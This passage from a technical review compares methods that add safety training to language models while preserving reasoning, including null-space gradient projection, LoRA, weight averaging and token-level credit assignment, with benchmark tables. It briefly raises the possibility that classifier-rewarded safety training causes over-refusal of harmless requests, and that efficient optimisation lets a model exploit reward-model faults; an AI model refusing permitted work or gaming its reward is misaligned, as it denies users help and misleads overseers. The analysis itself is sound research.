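The theory thus predicts that LoRA will work when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be kept is complex, but will do badly when both are simple. To test this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason. They measured the abilities it retained on three language benchmarks: COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event; MultiRC, which asks questions about a passage; and CB, which asks whether a text supports a claim. As predicted, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability.

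The test is fairly weak support for the theory. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure D for either kind of ability. They assumed that following instructions has a lower dimension because it seems less complex than reasoning. The model was also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model they trained, and the benchmarks were different. Either difference could have caused the failure. The theory also assumes that the two tasks use separate directions, which researchers still dispute for real networks.

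LoRA limits how many directions an update has but does not choose them to avoid the ones reasoning depends on. In a further experiment on the 14-billion model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman took a finished rank-4 update and removed the parts along the 64 strongest directions of the original weights. This reduced safety, so they tried scaling up the rest by up to 25 per cent. The best resulting model beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, but did slightly better on one programming benchmark and slightly worse on the other. The strength of a direction in a weight matrix is only a rough guide to whether it matters for reasoning. Recording the matrix's inputs while the model works on real problems gives more direct information.

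### Projecting the safety gradient

Niu and colleagues use such recordings in null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), a modified form of GRPO. It works in four steps:

1. Run 1,000 general examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the original model. For each weight matrix W, record the input it receives at every token. Placed side by side, these inputs form a matrix K, and the outputs are V = WK.
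2. Find the directions that the recorded inputs hardly use. To do this, multiply K by its transpose and split the result into perpendicular directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the recorded input lies along it. Keep the directions with an eigenvalue of 0.0005 or less and build a projection matrix P from them.
3. Run GRPO on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, without a KL penalty. Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, supplies the reward.
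4. At every training step, compute the safety gradient G for each matrix as usual, but update the weights with GP instead of G.

If the recorded inputs have no component at all along the directions in P, then PK = 0. For any step size η,

(W + ηGP)K = WK + ηGPK = WK = V

The update has changed the matrix, but the matrix gives the same outputs as before for every recorded input.

Suppose one row of a weight matrix has three weights, and the inputs in K, such as (5, 4, 0), span the plane of the first two axes. The projection then keeps only the third coordinate, so a safety gradient of (2, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3). Without the projection, the update would change the output for (5, 4, 0) by 2·5 + 1·4 + 3·0 = 14 times the step size, but with it the output stays the same. If a harmful request produces the input (1, 0, 6), its output still changes by 18 times the step size, so the model can learn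 to treat that request differently.

Niu and colleagues prove that the projected gradient never points against the safety objective, but it may be zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from. A gradient of (2, 1, 0), for example, would become (0, 0, 0) if it lay entirely within the directions that general tasks use. The method works only if safety training has some useful direction outside those.

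In their experiments it evidently did. The table includes HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, which Niu and colleagues used without added jailbreak attacks.

| Model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 7.50% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, NSPO | 0.18% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 27.1% |
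| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 13.83% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NSPO | 0.50% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

None of the maths scores moved by more than about a point. The largest loss on any of the seven general benchmarks was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction-following. DPO on safety labels left Llama two points safer than NSPO did on SORRY-Bench, but almost 14 points less accurate on GSM8K. This looks more like a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than a different balance within the old one, although each method has only one result per model.

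The training may have caused over-refusal, because the reward came from a safety classifier, which is not designed to score a helpful answer above a refusal. None of the 14 benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, but the steady maths and coding scores show that the model did not start refusing ordinary problems.

### The comparison with a KL penalty

Niu and colleagues also ran GRPO without the projection, once with a KL penalty and once without. The models trained without the penalty became much safer but lost much general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but removed much of the safety gain. Only NSPO did well on both safety and general ability. A plausible reason is that the training prompts came from a safety dataset, so the penalty discouraged change on the prompts where the model's behaviour had to change. The projection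 allows change on those prompts wherever their inputs differ from the general ones.

The result depends on how strong the penalty was. Niu and colleagues give its coefficient, β, as 0.1 in their description of the experiments but as 0.001 in their table of settings. They also report results for only one strength. Runs with a range of penalties would show what trade-offs ordinary GRPO can achieve, and some of them might come close to NSPO. Without those runs, the ablation shows only that the projection beat one particular penalty.

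NSPO does have a practical advantage. Without the penalty, training doesn't have to compare each answer with a frozen copy of the model. For Llama, an NSPO step took 85 seconds, compared with 108 for GRPO with the penalty, but used about 2 per cent more memory.

The same experiments suggest that a large update can be harmless if it lies in directions that general tasks do not use. In plots of the Qwen weights, NSPO moved them further than either version of GRPO did. On general prompts, however, the model's internal representations shifted about as much under NSPO as under GRPO with the penalty, and less than under GRPO without it. Niu and colleagues made these plots with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions but does not reliably preserve distances, so the comparison is rough. If it is right, it supports the idea that the location of the change matters, but not the argument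 that safety needs only a small change.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof that NSPO preserves outputs relies on some eigenvalues being exactly zero. In practice they almost never are, so Niu and colleagues treat eigenvalues below a threshold as zero. If these really were zero, the first layer would give its old outputs on the recorded examples, so the second layer would receive its old inputs, and so on through the whole network. With a threshold, each layer's outputs can change slightly, and later layers then receive inputs that differ from the recorded ones. Niu and colleagues record K only once, from the original model, so the projection doesn't adjust as these differences build up.

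The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside the sample. In the three-weight example, a new geometry problem might produce the input (5, 4, 0.1), and the projected update would then change the output by 0.3 times the step size. This is small compared with 14, but a long chain of thought takes thousands of passes through the network, and small changes can occasionally lead to a different reasoning step.

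The proof also doesn't cover training with an optimiser such as Adam, the usual choice for language models. It assumes plain gradient descent, in which the weights move exactly along the projected gradient. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can tilt the update back towards the protected directions.

In principle, recording more examples should strengthen the protection and make safety harder to learn. More examples use more directions, which leaves a smaller null space for the safety update. Niu and colleagues report this trade-off in their averaged scores as the sample grew from about 500 to 2,000 examples. It is hard to see in the individual Qwen results:

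| Examples recorded | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | Harmful answers, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 82.1% | 74.9% | 20.9% | 0.56% |
| 1,024 | 83.1% | 75.0% | 23.9% | 0.71% |
| 1,536 | 83.2% | 75.1% | 23.6% | 0.83% |
| 2,048 | 82.5% | 75.1% | 22.7% | 1.21% |

Harmful answers on ALERT, another set of adversarial requests, rose steadily but from a very low level. The changes in the other columns were small and mostly levelled off or reversed. Changing the eigenvalue threshold by a factor of 100 had similarly little effect, and GSM8K accuracy stayed between 81.2 and 82.2 per cent. Within the range that Niu and colleagues tried, the method does not need careful tuning.

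The source of the examples also mattered little. GSM8K accuracy was 83.2 per cent when K came only from code and 82.9 per cent when it came only from maths. The protection therefore seems to extend to tasks outside the sample, perhaps because code and arithmetic share most of the directions they use. However, both models were chat models, and the maths benchmarks need fairly short solutions, so the results do not show whether 1,000 examples would protect a reasoning model's long chains of thought.

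### Protecting a loss instead of every output

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the *SAVeR²* team) also project the safety gradient in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, but they protect far fewer directions. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, is designed to keep the model's loss steady on small reference datasets, without requiring every layer to give the same outputs as before.

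For each reference dataset, they compute the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A very small step perpendicular to that direction leaves the loss unchanged. They turn the reference gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, written u₁, u₂ and so on, and subtract from the safety gradient g whatever lies along them:

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

The main experiments used only two such directions, one from data on helpfulness and one from data on truthfulness, in a space with billions of dimensions. For each direction, 100 to 200 examples were enough. The method can be added to SFT or DPO, whereas Niu and colleagues built theirs around reinforcement learning.

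The protection holds only for small steps, because the loss surface is curved. For example, if the loss is x² + y² and the weights are at x = 1 and y = 0, the loss rises fastest along x, so the method allows any step along y. A step of 0.1 raises the loss from 1 to 1.01, but a step of 1 doubles it. Sun and colleagues therefore recompute the reference directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. When they kept the first directions throughout a DPO run on Qwen, the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ended at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.4 per cent. Computing the extra gradients also lengthened SFT from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

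The method mostly protects the abilities represented in the reference data. In DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.9 per cent with only the helpfulness direction and 3.2 per cent with only the truthfulness direction. However, the model with only the truthfulness direction followed instructions less well than the model with both. Sun and colleagues describe the guarantee as local and do not claim that it protects every ability.

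### Freezing or averaging the weights

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes reasoning-preserved safety alignment (RPSA), a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues. During safety training, RPSA freezes the individual weights that are critical for reasoning. It finds them with the diagonal of the Fisher information, which scores each weight by the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a piece of text. A high score means that a small change in that weight alone would noticeably change the model's predictions.

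Scoring weights one at a time can make the restriction too strict or too loose. If reasoning always sends the input (1, 1) to a pair of weights, each weight affects the output, so both could get high scores, and the method would freeze them. But raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 would leave the output unchanged, and a null-space projection would allow that change. Conversely, thousands of weights that each score too low to be frozen could together cause a large change in the output.

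Weight averaging is simpler than any of these methods and needs no change to the training. Lin and colleagues studied it for RLHF in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). Developers keep the weights from before and after training and mix them:

W(mixed) = (1 − λ) · W(before) + λ · W(after)

With λ at 0.5, every weight ends up halfway between its values before and after training. Averaging shrinks the whole update equally, without trying to separate its useful parts from its harmful ones. Comparing it with a method that chooses which directions to change is therefore a good test of the view that location matters. If that view is right, the method that chooses directions should do better.

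Sun and colleagues compared their projection with averaging and LoRA. The table gives their results for SFT followed by DPO on 10,000 examples derived from PKU-SafeRLHF. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

| Model and training | Safety on StrongREJECT (higher is safer) | IFEval | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 56.6 | 67.3 | 22.9 | 71.1 |
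| Llama, plain training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama, averaging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 24.9 | 70.2 |
| Llama, LoRA | 99.9 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama, orthogonal projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 28.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 44.8 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, plain training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 31.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 31.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 21.0 | 64.8 |
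| Qwen, orthogonal projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 31.3 | 70.6 |

On Qwen, averaging recovered about 69 per cent of the IFEval score that plain training had lost and gave up 44 per cent of the safety gain. On Llama, it recovered 78 per cent and gave up 38 per cent. Because averaging recovered a larger share than it gave up on both models, shrinking an update is a reasonable remedy even when nobody knows which parts of it cause the damage.

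Orthogonal projection clearly beat averaging on Qwen for both safety and instruction-following. On Llama, the projected model was safer, but the averaged model followed instructions better. Choosing the directions in which the weights move helped, but by less than the comparison with plain training suggests.

These results show little about reasoning. Plain training lowered Qwen's GPQA score by about three points, and projection recovered only a third of a point. Llama began below chance on GPQA, so its scores there are almost no use for measuring reasoning. On MMLU, projection scored a point higher than plain training for Llama and a point and a half lower for Qwen. The clear benefit of projection was in following instructions.

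The summary score that Sun and colleagues report makes the improvement look broader than it is. The average gain over the original Qwen model rises from 34.0 per cent with plain training to 42.7 per cent with projection. This average is the mean percentage change across ten benchmarks, so a small change from a low starting score can have a large effect. Qwen's SimpleQA score was 3.33 per cent before training, 0.53 after plain training and 3.03 with projection. The 2.5-point difference between the two training methods accounts for about 86 per cent of the rise in the average. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

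The LoRA results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that changing the weights in fewer directions does less damage. Both models became very safe but much worse at following instructions, and Llama's GPQA score fell to 10.3 per cent. That is far below chance, so the model must often have refused or given an answer that could not be parsed. After SFT alone, the LoRA models scored 24.9 per cent (Llama) and 32.8 per cent (Qwen) on GPQA, so most of this damage came when DPO was added.

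Both are chat models, for which Xue and Mirzasoleiman would expect LoRA to work less well. But their theory also predicts that full training makes a model forget the old task completely, so it can't explain why LoRA did worse than full training here. LoRA probably did worse partly because a low rank limits how many directions the weights can move in, but not how far they move in each.

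## The view that the reward reaches the wrong tokens

Projection, LoRA and weight averaging all limit how a training signal can change the weights, but they don't improve the signal itself. RLHF scores a whole answer at once, so it makes sound reasoning less likely when the answer scores badly and mistakes more likely when the answer scores well. Some researchers see this as a cause of poor training, and it could also explain some of the damage to reasoning. The remedy is better credit assignment, which means working out which tokens led to the reward and directing the update at them.

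### One advantage for the whole answer

Training tries to raise the expected reward, J = E[R(y)], over the answers y that the model writes. Changing the weights changes J only by changing how likely each answer is. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = E[R(y) · ∇ log π(y)]

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

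∇J = E[(R(y) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)]

The baseline b is usually an average reward. Subtracting it reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as b doesn't depend on which token the model chose. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) sets out this derivation and notes that GRPO replaces R(y) − b with the answer's advantage. Every token then has the same multiplier.

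The same multiplier changes some tokens more than others. A token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, moves in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99 per cent and 0.7 for one at 30 per cent. The update therefore has most effect on tokens that had a low probability, which in a maths solution plausibly include those where the model chose between approaches.

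Suppose the model writes two answers to a maths problem. Answer A has correct reasoning but is rude, and the reward model gives it 0.2. Answer B is polite but contains a wrong step, and it gets 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1 for A and +1 for B. The update makes A's sound steps less likely and B's wrong step more likely, even though the difference in reward came mostly from tone.

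DPO has the same problem. Its loss raises the probability of the whole chosen answer relative to the whole rejected one. PPO can do better in principle, because its value function makes a separate estimate for each token. But Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that when these estimates are poor and small compared with the reward, most tokens in an answer still get advantages with the same sign.

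Longer answers make the problem worse, because a single advantage for all tokens then gives very little information about any particular step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, calls the single advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers. A solution to a GSM8K-type problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on AIME 2025.

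### When averaging corrects the error

A model writes many answers during training, so the same sound reasoning step will appear in both polite and rude ones. The long-run effect on that step depends on whether answers containing it score better, on average, than answers with a different step at the same point.

In the example, suppose the reward is 0.2 for correct reasoning plus 0.8 for politeness. If half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are polite, correct answers average 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. Training will therefore favour sound reasoning overall, even though it makes the sound reasoning in answer A less likely.

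With few samples, chance can reverse this. In a group of four correct and four wrong answers, the wrong ones will have the higher average reward about one time in seven. When 25 such groups are combined, that happens less than one time in a thousand. But the groups come from different prompts, so combining them mainly reduces the error for habits that recur, such as checking a result. The credit for a step that matters in only one problem still depends on the few answers to that problem.

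More samples do not help when style and correctness are correlated. Suppose the model's careful solutions tend to be curt, so that only 25 per cent of correct answers are polite, compared with 75 per cent of wrong ones. Correct answers then average a reward of 0.4 and wrong ones 0.6. Because wrong steps do lead to higher rewards at this stage, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same difference.

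This may not last, because training also makes the model more polite. Once every answer is polite, correct ones score 1.0 and wrong ones 0.8. By then, though, correct solutions may be too rare for training to bring them back.

### Dividing the reward among the tokens

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces attention-based credit, which divides the reward model's score among the answer's tokens using attention weights the model already computes. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a transformer processes the current one. Chan's team takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the point where it produces the score, averages them over the attention heads, and rescales them to sum to one over the answer. Each token's reward is its weight multiplied by the score, so if the answer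 scores 0.8 and a token has 40 per cent of the attention, its reward is 0.32.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the answer's score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats good and bad parts of an answer the same way if both attract attention. It can concentrate the reward on part of an answer, but it can't reward a sound step and penalise a rude remark that follows it.

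They tested the method on film reviews, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models from GPT-2 up to 7 billion parameters. It raised the average reward during training on all three tasks, though only slightly on summaries. In dialogue, the reward averaged 6.55, compared with 5.78 for ordinary RLHF. But spreading the score evenly over all the tokens gave 6.44, so most of the gain came from giving the model some reward at every token rather than from choosing the right tokens. On film reviews, however, spreading the score evenly did worse than ordinary RLHF, and attention-based credit did better than both.

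RED, short for reward redistribution, can give tokens in one answer opposite signs. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the reward model's scoring layer after every token instead of only at the end. A token's reward is the change in this running score:

rₜ = R(prompt, answer up to token t) − R(prompt, answer up to token t − 1)

Suppose the running score for answer A starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6 after the sound reasoning and falls to 0.2 after the rude ending. The reasoning then gets a reward of +0.1 and the ending gets −0.4. RED works only if the reward model's scores for unfinished answers are reliable, but developers normally train the model on complete answers. If the model rates B's wrong step highly because the step is well written, RED will reward the mistake directly.

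Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO on question answering. The reward rose for all three base models, but the judgments of GPT-4, which compared each trained model with its SFT starting point, were less clear:

| Base model | PPO: wins / losses | PPO with RED: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

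RED produced a large improvement for the oldest model. For the two newer ones, it mostly turned ties into wins and losses, and the margin between wins and losses hardly changed.

Reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its token rewards from a model trained with DPO. Each reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the DPO model to its probability under the original model. With β at 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled gets a reward of about +0.07, and one whose probability has fallen to a quarter gets about −0.14. As Chen and colleagues point out, RTO adds a training stage and has DPO's limitations. Since DPO often makes chosen answers less probable as well as rejected ones, good tokens can get negative rewards.

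People can also label parts of an answer themselves. Wu and colleagues gave separate rewards to short segments of text, though Li and colleagues note that this requires laborious labelling. Such labels contain information that a score for the whole answer lacks, because someone who prefers one answer overall can still mark its third line as wrong.

### Why redistribution keeps the same target

Chan's and Li's teams both argue that their methods leave the optimal policy unchanged. The argument rests on potential-based shaping, a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to every partial answer, and shaping adds the change in Φ to the reward for each token:

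extra reward for token t = Φ(answer up to t) − Φ(answer up to t − 1)

The intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are summed over an answer, leaving only the last potential minus the first. RED uses the running score as its potential, so an answer's rewards add up to its final score minus the score for the prompt alone. For answer A, the rewards of +0.1 and −0.4 add up to 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Answer B's rewards add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. B still earns 0.6 more than A, so the policy that earned the most reward before redistribution still earns the most after it.

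If training credits each token with all the rewards from that point onwards, RED would change only the noise in the gradient. Those rewards add up to the final score minus the running score before the token. The running score is already fixed when the model chooses the token, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. In the example where careful solutions are curt, training with RED would still favour the wrong steps on average.

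In practice, PPO relies partly on a learned value function, which is inaccurate at first. Token rewards can supply information that the value function has not yet learned, so they can change the updates as well as how noisy they are. Chan and colleagues' dialogue test fits this explanation, because the value function's error was much lower with attention-based credit.

Their proof is less exact when a model samples its answers. An early token's share of the attention depends on what the model writes later, so the potential depends on the partial answer alone only if the model always continues it the same way. They suggest averaging over the possible continuations.

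The guarantee rules out one kind of harm, but it also preserves every fault in the reward. If the reward model fails to detect B's error, or detects it but gives more weight to tone, B keeps its 0.6 lead however training divides the score among the tokens. Chan and colleagues warn that more efficient optimisation could help the model exploit such faults. They saw no sign of this in their experiments but did not explore it fully.

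Li and colleagues also trained models for helpfulness and safety together, using a separate score for each. RED usually made the answers safer with PPO. With RLOO, a simpler algorithm without a value function, LLaMA 7B's helpfulness score rose from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe answers fell from 44.2 to 37.0 per cent. The theoretical guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and a real training run can end far from it.

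### Keeping the advantage and changing its weight

S2T-RLHF divides the credit among sentences before dividing it among tokens. Chen and colleagues reason that people judge claims, instructions and tone, which usually take at least a sentence to express. A score for a whole answer is already a noisy measure of preference, and splitting it among hundreds of tokens could amplify the noise. Their method has three steps:

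1. Delete one word at a time from a sentence, usually a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, and record how the reward model's score changes. Up to three such tests per sentence produce an estimate of its influence.
2. Divide the credit among the sentences with a formula from bargaining theory, chosen to keep one sentence from taking nearly all of it.
3. Divide each sentence's share among its tokens with a small network that learns alongside the policy.

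In practice, each share becomes a weight on the answer's advantage, up to a limit. Because the weights are never negative, the sound steps in answer A would still become less likely, though perhaps by less than the rude ending.

Chen's team trained Gemma 2 9B on a public dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini judged the S2T model better than the one trained with ordinary RLHF in about 53 per cent of comparisons and worse in 36.5 per cent. Training with token weights alone was more likely to become unstable early at aggressive settings, which supports the argument for using sentences. But deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, so the first step may partly measure how much the reward model penalises bad grammar.

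Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from GRPO and estimate whether making each token more likely would raise the reward. They run the reward model backwards to find how its score would respond to a small change in each input token. From this they compute g, the direction in which the policy's logits at that position should move to raise the score. A second direction, k, makes the token that the model actually wrote more likely. Their product, d = g · k, is positive when reinforcing the token should raise the reward. For an answer with T tokens and advantage A, the token's new advantage is

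Aₜ = A · wₜ, where wₜ = T · softmax(A · d / τ) at token t

The softmax turns the values into positive shares that sum to one, so the weights average one. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are, and in the main experiments they were limited to between 0.25 and 4.

If we treat answer A as two tokens, the sound reasoning has d = +0.5 and the rude ending has d = −0.5. With an advantage of −1 and τ = 1, their weights are 0.54 and 1.46. The reasoning therefore gets an advantage of −0.54 and the ending −1.46, where ordinary GRPO would give both −1. The update still makes the sound reasoning less likely, but most of the penalty falls on the rude ending. If the reward model also scored the reasoning low, the method would not protect it in this way.

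Hu and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their method had a higher average than GRPO on every measure. The gains varied widely. On AlpacaEval, the Qwen base model's win rate rose from 37.4 to 49.6 per cent, while the instruction-tuned Qwen's rose from 72.8 to 73.7, a gain smaller than the variation between seeds. Seven people also chose the best of four answers to each of 120 prompts, with each answer coming from a version of the Qwen base model trained with a different method. The new method's answers won on 78 prompts and GRPO's on 20.

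The best evidence that the position of the credit matters comes from one of their ablations, in which they shuffled each answer's weights among its tokens. The AlpacaEval win rate fell to 32.6 per cent, below ordinary GRPO, so uneven weights alone were not enough to produce the gain.

Comparisons between the rival methods are less consistent. Li and colleagues found that attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO at question answering. Hu and colleagues found that RED did far worse than plain GRPO, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 13.2 per cent. Each team was testing a competitor to its own method, and Hu's team used RED with a different algorithm from those Li's team used. Either the methods are sensitive to the setup or researchers do not tune competing methods well enough.

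Lafuente-Mercado argues that LoRA can also make some token weights meaningless. One common scheme, for example, gives more weight to tokens whose probability has shifted furthest from the original model's. Under LoRA, these shifts can be tiny for every token, so after rescaling, the weights may be nearly equal or concentrate on a few tokens for no good reason.

His alternative, ARCA, compares the model's last internal representation of each token with and without the correction, and gives more weight to tokens where the difference is larger. In a small test on the MATH benchmark with Qwen3 1.7B, ARCA's weights avoided both extremes, but its accuracy was only competitive with that of the other schemes. The concern does not apply directly to methods that take token credit from the reward model, but it could affect RTO if the DPO model was trained with LoRA. Anyone who combines a restricted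 update with token credit to protect reasoning should check that the two work together.

### Answer rewards and the chain of thought

Developers can hide a reasoning model's chain of thought from the grader, so that the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look polite or safe. But the policy gradient covers every token the model wrote, so the answer's advantage still scales the update for each token in the hidden chain.

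Suppose some chains include a check of the result and others do not. The model hedges its final answer 60 per cent of the time after a check and 10 per cent of the time without one. If the grader scores hedged answers at 0.4 and confident ones at 0.8, chains with a check average 0.56 and chains without one average 0.76. Training therefore makes checking less common, even though the grader's input never includes a check. If checking also made the answers more accurate, the model would lose accuracy unless the reward for being correct was large enough to compensate.

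This effect is part of the true gradient, since the chain influences the answer. With few samples, harmless features of the chain also gain or lose probability by accident, because of unrelated features of the answer. Because the same weights produce both parts, an update to the answer can change the chain even if training assigns the chain's tokens zero advantage.

One remedy is to reward the chain and the reply separately. A program could score the result for correctness, with that advantage applied to the chain, and a reward model could score the reply for tone, with that advantage applied to the reply. If a reasoning model had written A and B, A's sound chain would get +1 and its rude reply −1, while B's faulty chain would get −1 and its polite reply +1. Alignment-weighted DPO, presented at ICLR in 2026, does something similar with preference pairs, weighting the reasoning and the final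 answer separately.

Separate rewards can protect reasoning in a way that redistribution can't, because the correctness score adds information. But the reply usually repeats the result, so a tone reward would still reinforce B's wrong number. The chain would also get no credit for useful planning, such as deciding how to break bad news gently. And many requests have no result that a program can check.

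### What the experiments measured

A method could do less damage to reasoning, even without correcting the reward, if it produced the same behaviour while changing the model less. The evidence on this conflicts. Chan and colleagues found that attention-based credit earned more reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every level of KL divergence from the original model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the S2T model diverged more from the original than the ordinary RLHF model did, though it also earned more reward. Less divergence would not guarantee better reasoning, as OpenAI found when it tried a larger KL penalty on InstructGPT.

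Four studies tested assigning credit to individual tokens or sentences in preference training, but none of their main results include accuracy on a reasoning benchmark both before and after training.

| Study | Training tasks | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Film reviews, summaries, dialogue | Reward, speed, KL divergence, AlpacaEval |
| Li and colleagues | Questions, summaries, helpfulness and safety | Reward, safety, GPT-4 preferences |
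| Chen and colleagues | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Reward, KL divergence, stability, model preferences |
| Hu and colleagues | General instructions | Reward, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, human preferences |

The closest is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that includes some maths, reasoning and coding questions. The Qwen base model scored 6.76, compared with 7.70 after training with GRPO and 7.99 after training with Hu and colleagues' method. Another language model graded the answers, and the score averages reasoning with writing and other tasks, so better-written answers could hide a fall in reasoning.

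Hu and colleagues leave tests on maths and code to future work. Li and colleagues say that RED can't accurately reward each reasoning step, so it is unlikely to improve maths or coding without specialised data. ARCA was tested on maths, but the training in that test rewarded correct answers, so the result does not show whether preference training would have damaged maths ability.

A method could score well on these measures without having found the tokens responsible. Zhang defines a step's credit as the average change in reward when one returns to the state before the step, replaces it, and lets the model continue. Attention, running scores and gradients are substitutes that need less computation, but researchers should check them against such comparisons. Testing 50 steps of a single solution, with 20 continuations of each original step and 20 of its replacement, would require 2,000 partial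 answers.

Misplaced credit also can't explain some of the largest losses. The short-refusal training that damaged s1.1-32B so badly used SFT, which has no reward to misplace. Niu and colleagues' baselines did include reinforcement learning, but they were trained on safety conversations and lost accuracy on maths. Such a loss has to come through the weights that different tasks share. Misplaced credit is a more plausible cause when people's preferences are applied to reasoning itself, as when annotators compare worked solutions partly on style.

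## The view that the damage comes from the training data and its timing

Training on short refusals cut s1.1-32B's accuracy by about half, and the model would almost never have written those refusals itself. Some researchers think that training on such text is the main cause of the damage. A model that learns to reproduce someone else's text has to change its wording, format and length as well as its behaviour, and those extra changes can spread to unrelated tasks. If so, developers should train on text close to what the model already writes. Huang and colleagues suspected something similar when DeepSeek-32B lost only about a point after training on examples that a related model had written. A second remedy is to teach the behaviour during pretraining, so that the model needs less correction afterwards.

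### What SFT forgets and reinforcement learning keeps

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on three new tasks: maths problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools. They compared SFT with GRPO on the same prompts. The SFT examples for maths and chemistry were solutions with correct final answers, generated by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o respectively. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They measured how much each model had forgotten on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval and a set of short programming problems.

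A single choice of settings can favour either method, so the team trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was sharpest in maths, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop. The two methods differed in the same way when used to train a robot-control model to pick up a can.

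To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on those. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while GRPO allowed the network to converge on any correct labels.

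Forgetting depended on how far the network's output probabilities had moved on the new task, measured by KL divergence. A quadratic curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across both methods, and for 71 per cent in the language models. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure, and changes in the network's internal activations for 52 to 55 per cent. The number of directions in the weight updates explained none of the variation, since every method produced full-rank updates.

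These comparisons count against the simplest version of the view that location matters, namely that smaller updates do less damage, but not against null-space projection, which allows large updates in directions that general tasks do not use.

The small experiment also separates the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. The team calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence, then trained the network on them with plain SFT. It forgot even less than it did with GRPO. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. SFT is therefore not harmful when it uses the right examples.

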